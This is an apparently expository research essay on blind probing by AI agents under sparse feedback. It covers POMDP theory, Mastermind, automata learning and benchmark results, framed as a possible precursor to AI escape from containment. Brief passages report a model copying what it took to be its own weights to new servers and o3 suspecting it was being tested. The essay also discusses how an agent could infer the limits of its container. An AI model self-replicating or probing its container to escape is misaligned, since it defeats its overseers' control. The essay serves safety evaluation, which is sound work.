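# Information gathering under partial observability as a precursor capability for autonomous AI agents

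## What blind probing is and why safety evaluators care about it

Blind probing is finding out how something hidden works by acting on it and observing its limited responses. A person does this when flipping unmarked light switches to see what each one controls. AI systems that act on their own do it whenever they encounter software, machinery or rules that nobody has described to them. Safety evaluators, the people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, care about blind probing because a system would probably have to learn how the environment meant to contain it works before it could leave.

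### An undocumented program

For example, a program without a manual might have four unlabelled switches, which we can call A to D, and a button. Pressing the button displays either "accepted" or "rejected". The program accepts a setting whenever B is up and D is down, regardless of A and C, but nothing on the screen reveals this.

An AI system is given the job of finding the rule. It presses the button with all four switches down, then with all four up, and the program rejects both settings. It accepts B up alone, B with A, and B with C, but rejects B with D. After six of the sixteen possible settings, the obvious guess is that B must be up and D must be down. That guess is correct, but the results don't prove it. A rule that also forbids A and C from being up together fits the same six results. In all, 1,024 rules fit them, one for each way of filling in the ten untried settings, so the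 system is relying on an expectation that rules tend to be simple. A seventh press, with only A, B and C up, would rule out the rule that forbids A and C together. Repeating an earlier press would rule out nothing unless the program has a memory, in which case it could be the most useful test available.

An *agent* is an AI model that acts in steps, seeing the result of each step before choosing the next. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a stricter definition, with requirements including tool use and the pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight.) *Partial observability* means that an agent sees only part of what determines the outcome of its actions. In the example, it sees the switches but not the rule. The rule is the *hidden structure*, a term that also covers a layout or an internal state that the agent has to infer. Each press is a *query*,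 an action taken to obtain information, and the one-word replies are *sparse feedback*, meaning responses that are rare or carry little information. Since the agent cannot see the rule, it can rely only on the record of its own actions and their results. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of an agent, which chooses each action based on that history.

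*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the switches example. It tested large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI models that current agents run on. Each agent had to identify a hidden deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states, moves between states with each letter it reads, and accepts or rejects a word depending on the state it ends in. An agent could submit a word and learn only whether the machine accepted it. It could also propose a complete machine, and the test software either confirmed the match or returned a word on which the two machines gave different results. Such counterexamples help a lot, and an undocumented program doesn't provide them.

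Partial observability is messier outside such puzzles. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) uses three test worlds that hide different things. In simulated office software, the agent sees that an operation succeeded but doesn't see the business rules that change permissions and trigger further changes in other database tables. In a text world of rooms and containers, it reads a description of the room it is in but can't see what is in other rooms or closed boxes. In a set of simulated scientific problems, it gets sensor readings and has to infer their causes. I think the office software is the most difficult of the three because its feedback can mislead the agent, correctly reporting that an operation succeeded but leaving out the changes that followed in other tables.

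The software that supplies a model's observations, memory and tools is called the *harness*. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. In the switches example, a harness that dropped the first three answers from memory would make a capable model look poor. Menaged and colleagues had to choose what their harness would keep. It carried every query and answer forward to the next step but discarded the model's reasoning in between.

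Many agents also get their habits from *reinforcement learning* (RL), training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent acts and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, that indicates how good that state is. The agent's habits therefore depend on what earns the reward. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the conventional arrangement, in which success at the task earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so that every action serves the task. If trainers rewarded the agent at the switches for obtaining a single "accepted", the third press would earn the full reward, and the agent would never find out that D has any effect.

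### Choosing the evidence and reading it

If the agent were given the answers for all sixteen settings, it would still have to infer the rule, but it wouldn't have to decide which settings to try. Computer scientists call learning from a fixed set of examples passive learning, and learning from queries the learner chooses active learning. Blind probing is active learning, so a test that supplies the data doesn't measure how well the agent chooses what to try.

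To separate planning failures from reasoning failures, Menaged and colleagues gave the words collected by each failed agent to three standard algorithms for passive learning. If at least one algorithm could recover the hidden machine, the agent had gathered enough evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, so they counted a reasoning failure. If none could, they counted a planning failure. Planning failures were the main kind among the weaker models and made up a smaller share among the stronger ones. Some failures may have been misclassified as planning failures, because a better algorithm might have recovered the machine from the same words.

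*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) approached the same split by changing the test. Agents had to discover a hidden rule for choosing among four actions, and could design their own test cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9% on a scale where random choice earns zero and perfect choice earns 100. In another version, past graded cases stayed in view, so evidence accumulated without any probing, and the average score across models rose by 9.4 points. So gathering evidence was a separate difficulty for most of these models, although one of the eight, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with the extra evidence and also cut back its own probing the most.

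A model that can ask questions may not use the answers to choose its next question. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a fixed number of turns to query a hidden function, then tested their predictions on new inputs. A later version, *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), compares giving models each answer immediately with giving them all the answers together in the last turn. The models' reasoning looked much the same in both conditions. The illustrative cases come from two easy functions and models that are now old, so they provide little evidence about current agents, but the comparison is a good check on any test meant to measure active exploration.

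### Can and tends to

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a distinction used throughout safety testing: a *capability* is what a system can do, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a more careful account, which says a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates having a capability from showing it. An agent might be able to find the rule behind the switches but stop at the first "accepted" because nobody asked for more. Another agent with no greater skill might keep pressing buttons long after its task was over. An evaluator worried about escape would want to know about both capability and propensity.

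Exploration scores tend to mix an agent's ability with its tendency to probe. In the standard version of AdaExploreBench, the agent decides how much to probe. Llama-3.1-8B tried about five distinct cases per episode, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried about 113. A poor score after five probes could reflect a lack of ability or a habit of not looking, so Wang and colleagues also ran a version that forces a minimum number of probes. More probing did not always lead to a better score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash probed the most of all eight models but finished behind two others.

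Evaluators can measure capability better than propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most measures of propensity add up instances of a tendency without a formal model like those that compare a system's ability with a task's difficulty. Romero and colleagues have since released rubrics and test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. These do not include a tendency to probe. The closest is perhaps intrinsic motivation, which RL researchers have long used to encourage exploration.

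### One activity under several names

"Blind probing" is not a settled term. Some researchers write of active or autonomous exploration, and others use terms tied to a particular test. *SeekerGym* (2026), for instance, uses the term "information seeking". Its test requires an agent to find passages of a document it cannot see and judge from its search results what is still missing. The terms overlap, but the tests differ considerably in how much information a query returns.

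| Label | Source | What is hidden | What a query returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive discovery | Menaged and colleagues | A machine that accepts or rejects words | One bit of acceptance, or a counterexample to a full proposal |
| Black-box interaction | Yin and colleagues | A function, such as a cipher, a circuit or a moving object | Usually the function's output for the chosen input |
| Proactive exploration | Wang and colleagues | A decision rule that can change without notice | The payoff of each of the four actions |
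| Information seeking | *SeekerGym* | Passages of a document | Matching text, or nothing if no passage is close enough |

Only the automaton test gives feedback nearly as sparse as the switches' "accepted" or "rejected". Yin and colleagues named their benchmark ORACLE, after the oracles of myth that return only yes or no, but many of its boxes return much more. A query to a hidden mechanical system, for example, returns the coordinates of every object in it. Doing well on these boxes shows that a model can choose inputs and generalise from detailed outputs, which is a weaker result than succeeding with one-word replies.

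### Escape, reconnaissance and situational awareness

Safety evaluators care about blind probing because it is related to three abilities that are more dangerous. *Escape* is an AI system leaving the environment meant to contain it. *Reconnaissance*, in security, is finding out how a system is laid out before acting on it. *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested.

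Each seems to need the ability to find out what is hidden. Reconnaissance is almost by definition blind probing, with the layout of a computer system as the hidden structure. The link is less direct for escape. An agent's instructions seldom describe the limits of its container, so the agent would have to infer them from which actions succeed and which fail. But it might also know from its training data how such containers usually work, or might find the way open. Self-copying takes little discovery when the opportunity is in plain view. The International AI Safety Report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the opportunity.

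The link is weakest for situational awareness. Whether a task is a test is a hidden fact, but a model can often guess it from the wording alone. The same report reproduces reasoning from evaluations of OpenAI's o3, in which the model noted that its tasks made no sense and suspected a test, without having run any experiment to find out. An agent could be good at this kind of passive inference and still be poor at choosing queries.

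The report's list of capabilities relevant to loss of control, which is not presented as complete, includes situational awareness, evasion of oversight and autonomous replication, but not information gathering. The idea examined here is that several of the listed capabilities depend on information gathering. That would make it a *precursor capability*, a measurable ability that a more dangerous ability depends on and that should appear before it. Even then, it would be only one ingredient of loss of control, which according to the report also requires a propensity to use such capabilities harmfully and a deployment that gives the system the access to do so.

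The same skill has ordinary uses. Debugging is largely a matter of changing one thing, running the program and seeing what happens. *Model Learning* (2019) surveys a formal version of this method from software engineering, in which a learning algorithm repeatedly tests a software component and builds a model of its behaviour from the results. Experimental science works in the same way, and one of the tasks set by Yin and colleagues is a simple experiment in which a model chooses when to observe a moving object's position and has to work out the law of its motion. Developers who want agents that can debug code or run experiments therefore have good reason to improve this skill, and a high score is not a sign of bad intent.

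### Three claims

The case for treating blind probing as a warning sign rests on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true. The most basic is that agents can choose informative queries and draw the right conclusions from sparse answers, without recognising the puzzle from their training data or relying on a harness to do this for them.

Skill at blind probing also has to be general. Unless an agent that is good at unlabelled switches is also good at unfamiliar office software and networks, a harmless puzzle measures only skill at puzzles. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) contains a task that tests generality within a single domain. Every episode brings a new machine, so an agent can reuse its method of testing but not its earlier answers. However, all the machines combine the same four mechanisms, so an agent may learn to tell those four apart without learning anything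 that helps it elsewhere.

The last claim, that measuring the skill warns of danger in time, requires the most assumptions. Blind probing would have to be necessary for the dangerous ability. The harmless skill would also have to appear long enough before the dangerous one for a developer to respond, such as by tightening the containment or holding back a release. If scores on switch puzzles and success at reconnaissance rose in the same month, the puzzles might measure ability very well and still give no warning.

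## Theory: how much sparse feedback can reveal

Statisticians, mathematicians and computer scientists worked out most of the theory of blind probing between the 1950s and the 1990s, with ideal reasoners in mind. The theory gives the best result that any agent could reach with a given kind of feedback. It can't show how good a particular agent is, but a test score means little without that limit for comparison. If an agent needs 650 guesses to find a hidden code, that may be a very poor result or the best possible one, depending on how much each guess reveals.

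### Acting without seeing the whole state

The standard model of the problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
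- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- a set of observations
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent knows all six parts, but not which state it is in.

One observation often fits several states, so the agent has to remember something about the past. It doesn't need the full record. It can keep a *belief state* b, which gives each possible state a probability, and in this model nothing else about the past would help it act. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

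b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability, under the old beliefs, that the action would lead to s′. The factor O weights this probability by how well s′ explains the observation. Dividing by the last term, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how an agent updates its beliefs about its position with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. An agent that is equally likely to be on any of those three tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west (at a wall, it stays where it is). If it doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is on the fourth square rises from 33% to 45%. A second move east without seeing the goal raises it to about 74%. The agent has seen only identical squares, but it now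 has a fair idea of where it is because not seeing the goal is also evidence about its position.

Any action in the model can change the world, earn a reward and produce information, and the agent has to weigh all three together. The model has no separate category for information gathering.

The program with the four unlabelled switches fits this model if its hidden rule counts as part of the state. There are 16 settings and 65,536 possible rules, which makes about a million states. Pressing the button never changes the rule, so a press only eliminates the rules that don't fit the answer. But Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of the world. Here, that means a list of the possible rules and a starting probability for each, and the update formula supplies neither.

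### The tiger problem

In the best-known example from the same paper, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the good door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random.

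With no information, opening a door has an expected value of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it hears the tiger on the left again, that probability rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door becomes worth doing.

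| Reports, all pointing to the same side | Belief that the tiger is there | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 9.4 |

After one report, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but opening a door would still be a mistake. The penalty for a wrong choice is ten times the reward for a right one, so opening a door has a positive expected value only if the agent's belief that the door is safe exceeds about 0.91.

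Two contradictory reports cancel out and return the belief to 0.5, so the belief depends only on how many more reports favor one side than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports, which takes about 2.7 listens on average. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best policy waits for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens on average. An evaluator who saw only the number of listens might think the second agent slow or overcautious, although both agents follow the best policy for their situation.

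The agent can follow this policy by keeping a running count, without calculating any probabilities. So a language model that never mentions a probability in its reasoning may still be probing as well as possible. Evaluators can use the belief state as a standard for judging behaviour without expecting to find one written down.

### Bits and what they are worth

Uncertainty can be measured in bits. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the *entropy* of the belief is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely doors make 1 bit, and certainty makes 0. The *expected information gain* of a query q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

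EIG(q) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | q) H(bₒ)

Here bₒ is the belief after answer o. The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced a measure of this kind in 1956, building on Claude Shannon's work on communication. The first listen in the tiger problem reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.61, a gain of 0.39 bits. With 65% reliability, the gain is only 0.07 bits. The gains differ roughly sixfold, and the number of listens the best policy needs differs by nearly as much.

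On average, a query can't yield more information than its answer carries. A reply of "accepted" or "rejected" therefore yields at most 1 bit on average. It yields the full bit only if the agent considers the two replies equally likely, and it yields nothing if the agent can already predict the reply.

Lindley was considering experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An agent with a task usually needs the *value of information* instead, which is how much better it can expect to do by deciding after it gets an answer rather than before. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of this quantity to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, with later contributions from Lindley, Morris DeGroot and Ronald Howard, whose paper on information value appeared in 1966.

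An observation can give an agent information without improving its expected result. In one version of the tiger problem, the agent has to open a door once it stops listening. Ignoring the penalty for listening, one report improves its expected result from −45 to −6.5, a gain of 38.5. A second report adds another 0.21 bits but no further gain. If the reports agree, the agent opens the door it had already chosen, and if they disagree, both doors look equally bad, so it has no reason to switch.

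If the agent can also leave without penalty, a single report becomes worthless, because opening a door after it has an expected reward of −6.5, which is worse than leaving. Two reports together are worth about 5, because they agree about three times in four, and opening a door is then better than leaving. That is more than the total penalty of 2 for requesting them. But an agent that judged each query by its own immediate benefit would never make the first one.

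Information never has negative value for an agent that reasons correctly and maximises expected utility, because the agent can ignore whatever doesn't help (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025). Xu describes how information can hurt a decision maker who draws the wrong inference from it. A driver wants to change lanes and sees a truck in the next lane brake. Trucks in this example brake 10% of the time, and when they do, there is a 60% chance that a car hidden behind the truck is cutting in. A driver who never looked at the truck would stay in lane, with an expected loss of 0. A driver who notices the braking but relies on the overall 15% chance of a hidden car changes lanes, and the expected loss rises to 0.02.

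The same thing could happen to an AI agent. A model that does worse with extra evidence must be misreading that evidence or gathering less of its own. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with extra evidence in AdaExploreBench, and it also gathered less of its own.

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians do not all agree on what counts as a valid measure of information. Blackwell's approach avoids choosing a measure by ranking one experiment at least as high as another only if it is at least as useful for every possible decision. For example, a noisier copy of a test is never more useful than the original. Most pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way, so which query is more informative often depends on what the agent wants to do with the answer.

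### Mastermind with two kinds of answer

In the board game Mastermind, one player hides a code of four pegs in six colours, with repeats allowed. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible codes, or about 10.3 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. After each guess, the other player learns how many pegs are the right colour in the right place (black hits) and how many are the right colour in the wrong place (white hits). There are fourteen possible answers, so each guess can reveal at most about 3.8 bits.

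In *The Computer as Master Mind*, Knuth (1976) proved that five guesses are always enough to find the code. For every possible guess, his program counted the codes that each answer would leave, then chose the guess that left the fewest in the worst case. With colours numbered 1 to 6, its first guess is 1122. In one of Knuth's example games, the answer is a single black hit, which leaves 256 codes. The second guess, 1344, reduces these to 44, and the third, 3526, reduces them to seven. Each of those seven would give a different answer to the fourth guess, 1462, so the fifth guess is correct. Each of the first four answers supplies between 2.3 and 2.8 bits.

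Knuth calls the fourth guess "a brilliant stroke". It can't be the hidden code, because it conflicts with the earlier answers. But guessing any of the seven remaining codes could still leave more than one candidate, so guaranteeing a win in five requires a fourth guess that can't win immediately. An agent that has learned in training to make every action look like progress might never make such a guess.

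The most informative query isn't necessarily the best one. In Mastermind, an opening guess of 1234 has an expected information gain of about 3.06 bits, against 2.89 for 1122. But if the answer to 1234 is two white hits, 312 codes remain, and Knuth found that there then appeared to be no way to guarantee a win in five guesses. The choice of strategy depends on whether the player wants to minimize the average number of guesses or the maximum. According to the mathematics website Cut the Knot, Kenji Koyama and Tony Lai published a strategy in 1993 that averages 4.340 guesses but sometimes needs six.

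Now suppose the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". Each wrong guess eliminates one code, so a player who never repeats a guess needs 648.5 guesses on average. The first guess has an expected information gain of about 0.009 bits, roughly a three-hundredth of the gain from guessing 1122 in the ordinary game. As long as all codes are equally likely, every order of guessing without repeats is equally good, so Knuth's program would do no better than trying the codes in numerical order. Remembering past guesses still helps, because a player who chose at random from all the codes each time would need 1,296 guesses on average, about twice as many.

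This change in the answers makes the task about 150 times longer. Knuth thought his strategy was very close to the best possible average, which would leave little to gain from a better one. The form of the feedback can therefore matter far more than the prober's skill.

To judge how hard a blind-probing task is, an evaluator has to consider which questions the agent can ask as well as how long the answers are. A Mastermind player who could ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the first peg is one of three colours, would need at most eleven questions, because eleven halvings are enough to reduce 1,296 codes to one. A player who can only guess a code and be told "right" or "wrong" tests one code at a time, and the answer is nearly always "wrong".

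### Learning a hidden machine

A Mastermind code stays fixed, but software usually has memory, so what an action does can depend on what came before it. The simplest model of this is the finite automaton, the kind of machine that Menaged and colleagues hid from their agents. For example, a machine with two states can accept exactly the words with an even number of a's, because it only has to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even.

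*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the algorithm that became the standard method for identifying such a machine from outside. Maler and Mens list Edward Moore's thought experiments of 1956 and Mark Gold's work of 1972 as its forerunners. L* uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a word. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine and receives a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

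L* relies on the fact that two beginnings of a word lead to the same state unless some ending tells them apart. It keeps a table with beginnings as rows and endings as columns, and fills each cell by asking whether the machine accepts the combined word. *Learning Automata* (2024) sets out how the algorithm corrects this table:

1. If adding a letter to one of the beginnings produces a row unlike any so far, L* has found a new state and adds the longer beginning to the table.
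2. If two beginnings have the same row but differ once the same letter follows both, L* adds an ending that separates them.
3. When there is nothing left to correct, each distinct row becomes a state, and L* proposes the resulting machine.

If the proposal is wrong, L* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the table and starts correcting again.

For the machine that checks for an even number of a's, this takes five membership queries and one proposal. A machine that accepts only the word abba is harder. L* tries the empty word, a and b, and the machine rejects all three. All the rows are identical, so L* proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything. The counterexample has to be abba, the only word the proposal gets wrong. By testing the beginnings of abba, L* finds five states, but its second proposal returns to the start state after a wrong letter and so accepts babba.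 Another counterexample reveals a sixth state, a dead end that the machine can't leave, and the third proposal is correct.

Each wrong proposal reveals at least one new state, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The table also stays fairly small. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the running time as polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, which means that the work grows like a fixed power of the problem's size instead of doubling with each small addition.

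Without counterexamples, that guarantee disappears. Suppose the agent knows that the machine accepts exactly one of the 2ⁿ n-letter words made of a and b. Angluin imagines an opponent who hasn't yet settled on a word and rejects whatever the learner tries for as long as another candidate remains. Each query eliminates one candidate, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For a word of 20 letters, that is 1,048,575 queries to identify a machine with only 22 states. Letting the learner propose complete machines doesn't help if the only reply is yes or no, as in the right-or-wrong version of Mastermind. In the abba example, the counterexample revealed the word.

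An agent that doesn't know how many states a machine has can't identify the machine with certainty from membership queries alone, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers. Menaged and colleagues gave their agents an easier version of the problem by also providing counterexamples.

Random examples can partly replace the equivalence query. Angluin shows that instead of asking whether a proposal is correct, the learner can test it on randomly drawn words and be told the correct answer for each. To be 95% confident that the final machine is wrong on less than 5% of such words, the learner needs 74 words for its first proposal and about 14 more for each later one. These are few words, but the guarantee covers only typical ones. In the 20-letter example, a machine that rejects everything is wrong on about one word in a million and would almost certainly pass, even though it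 misses the only word that matters. Safety evaluators have reason to worry about this case because a weakness in a container may also be one action among a great many.

L* also assumes that the machine returns to its starting state before each new word, though later algorithms don't. Many real systems can't be restarted at will, and an agent that has changed something may be unable to repeat its experiment under the same conditions.

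### Why perfect planning is out of reach

The analysis so far has assumed that the ideal prober has unlimited time to think. In the tiger problem, the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps, because a complete plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of reports. With three actions and two possible reports, there are 2,187 plans for three steps, about 14 million for four, and about 600 trillion for five. Kaelbling and colleagues describe ways to discard most of them early, which is possible because many plans are not the best choice for any belief.

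When an agent can see the state, polynomial-time methods can find the best policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that when the agent sees only part of the state, even planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. That makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution. Limiting the search to compact policies makes the problem somewhat easier but still very hard, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. With no limit on the number of steps, some questions about the best plan are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

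These results concern the worst case, so AI agents could still become excellent at probing their environments. The best long-run policy for the tiger problem, for example, only requires keeping a simple count. But if P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, the results rule out a general method that is both fast and always optimal. Any practical agent will therefore use shortcuts, and shortcuts that work well in one kind of environment may fail in another.

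### What "general skill" can mean

In the switch example, how much the agent can learn from a few presses depends heavily on what it assumes at the start. Suppose it considers all 65,536 rules equally likely. After six presses, 1,024 rules remain, and exactly half of them accept any given untried setting. Each new press yields a full bit, but only about the setting tried. However well the agent chooses its presses, it can't generalise to untried settings and needs all sixteen presses to know the rule.

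Now suppose the agent assumes that each switch must be up, must be down or doesn't matter. There are only 3⁴ = 81 such rules. The same presses, in the same order, reduce them to 65, 50, 7, 3 and then 1. The agent is certain of the rule after five presses, and the sixth adds no information.

The agent is certain only because of its assumption. The rule that also forbids A and C together still fits every answer, but it isn't among the 81. If that is the true rule, one more press could reveal the mistake, but the agent is already sure of the answer, so it calculates an expected information gain of zero. Updating on more evidence won't help, because no evidence can raise the probability of a rule that started at zero. The agent can discover the mistake only if it keeps some probability for rules it hasn't thought of, or sometimes tests what it believes it knows.

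So no agent can be good at probing every possible world. In some worlds, even the best strategy can only rule out possibilities one at a time. Angluin describes a family of N possibilities, known as the double sunflower, in which each query eliminates at most one, so any strategy needs N − 1 queries in the worst case, even with all six kinds of query that the paper considers.

General skill has to mean something narrower, such as doing well across the kinds of hidden structure that actually occur. Keeping an accurate record, avoiding queries with predictable answers, and knowing when the evidence is strong enough to act could carry over almost anywhere. The rest of the skill is having good expectations. People who design software tend to use simple rules, familiar conventions and meaningful names. An agent that has learned this from its training data may need very few queries in an office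 program but do badly in an environment built to defy convention. Whether that counts as skill at probing or as background knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but the two would lead to different predictions about how well the agent does in an unfamiliar environment.

Theory offers one way to distinguish skill at probing from prior knowledge. In right-or-wrong Mastermind with random codes, no strategy can average fewer than 648.5 guesses. If an agent regularly needed only 300, that would show it knew something about how the codes had been chosen, not that it was better at probing than Knuth's program.

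## Controlled tests: hidden rules and counted queries

In a controlled test of blind probing, the experimenters pick the hidden rule and count every query, so they can check an agent's answer exactly and compare its query count with what a good algorithm would need. Current agents can find small hidden structures, sometimes very efficiently. They do much worse as the structure grows, mostly because they choose poor queries and lose track of the answers.

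### Eighty hidden machines

The test closest to the theory is agentic automata learning, which Menaged and colleagues introduced in June 2026. They randomly generated 80 finite automata, 20 each with two or three states, four or five, six or seven, and eight or nine. Every automaton used a two-letter alphabet, and the agent could make both kinds of query that L* uses, about single words and about whole automata. For each automaton, they allowed the agent up to twice as many queries as L* or a newer algorithm, TTT, needed, whichever number was smaller.

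L* and TTT identified all 80 machines. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 85% of the machines with four or five states, but no model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine. Even when Gemini succeeded on the largest machines, it used about 46% more queries than TTT.

Each percentage comes from 20 machines with one attempt at each. Gemini's 85% therefore means 17 machines, and its true success rate at that size could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The drop at eight or nine states is still too large to be chance. There are at most about 13 million different machines with five states and two letters (24 bits of uncertainty), and at most about 2 quadrillion with nine states (51 bits). The query budget grew with the number of queries the algorithms needed, so the agents weren't short of queries, but they had a much longer record of answers to keep track of.

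The other five models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 with its extended reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some steps, identified 15% of the machines with four or five states. The three models that did no extended reasoning identified none with four states or more. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A full run of a GPT model with reasoning would have cost too much. Single runs on some tasks had already taken up to 20 hours and cost up to $50.

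Menaged and colleagues found no run in which a model made the same sequence of queries as L* or TTT, although L* is a textbook algorithm that a model might have memorised. Gemini 3.1 Pro also proposed complete machines far more often than either algorithm would. For a machine that accepts any word containing the letter b, it proposed one that rejects everything, then one that accepts everything, then the right one. L* took six queries on the same machine and TTT took nine. Guessing works well when there are few plausible machines. With nine states, a guess is very unlikely to be right and is useful mainly for the counterexample it produces.

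### Poor queries or poor reasoning

When an agent failed to identify the hidden machine, Menaged and colleagues tested whether passive learning algorithms could recover it from the agent's queries and answers, to judge whether the agent had planned badly or reasoned badly. If the machine accepts only abba and the agent never tried abba, every answer was a rejection, and no algorithm could work out the machine from those answers.

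All six models failed both from insufficient evidence and from poor reasoning, although the weaker ones failed mostly from insufficient evidence. Some failures counted as poor reasoning may also involve insufficient evidence, because a passive algorithm prefers simple machines that fit the data and so can find the right one even when the evidence still allows others.

A simpler measure, which doesn't depend on these algorithms, counts the queries that are certainly wasted because they repeat an earlier query or propose a machine that an earlier answer contradicts. L* and TTT never make such queries. After about 60 steps, roughly 20% of the queries from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model on this measure, were wasted. The models could still see all the earlier answers, and the full record always fit in their context windows. However, the harness discarded their reasoning after each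 step, so they had to work out their conclusions again from the record. A harness that kept working notes might have reduced the waste.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated evidence from reasoning by supplying the evidence themselves. Their agents had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, using a limited budget for observations and experiments. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A will still change the outcome, so A looks like a direct cause. To rule this out, the agent has to hold B fixed while changing A.

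When the experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from controlled experiments, which held the other variables fixed, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With data from experiments that let the other variables vary, it did so in 9 of 15. It could usually identify causes from controlled experiments, but it didn't run such experiments on its own. In another test, the experimenters told it the direct causes and asked only for the size of each effect, and it ran no controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts.

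Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors across 13 models to experimental design. That figure probably makes the models' reasoning look better than it is. The scoring assigns each error to the earliest stage at which the agent fell short, so when an agent never ran the right experiment, the test can't show whether it would have misread the result. The comparison of 14 with 9 is better evidence, although it involves one model and few cases.

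With a budget 125 times as large, agents identified the right causes 78% of the time, up from 17%, but they still rarely ran controlled experiments. They ran none at any budget below the largest, and at the largest they ran one in only 15% of episodes. The agents had mostly tried more things, but an evaluator who saw only the final scores might have concluded that they had learned to experiment.

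### Measuring a question in bits

Most of these tests don't measure how informative each query was. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) does, using a version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, hunts for ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a question in ordinary language. A second player, the Spotter, sees the whole board and can answer only yes or no. The Captain has up to 15 questions and 40 shots.

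To score a question, the experimenters' software translates it into a short program and runs it on many sampled boards that fit what the Captain already knows. The share of boards that give "yes" is the probability p of that answer. Spotters make mistakes, so the calculation assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. If H(x) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x, the expected information gain is

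EIG = H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

The first term is the uncertainty about the Spotter's answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty caused by the Spotter's mistakes. A question that splits the boards evenly yields 0.53 bits, the most possible with such a Spotter. A question whose answer is "yes" on only a tenth of the boards yields 0.21 bits.

Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games between human players. The average human question was worth 0.35 bits of information, about two thirds of the maximum. They tested three models as Captain. Llama-4-Scout asked uninformative questions 18.5% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time, while GPT-5 and people rarely did. GPT-5 and people asked about eight questions per game, and the weaker models used nearly all 15 they were allowed.

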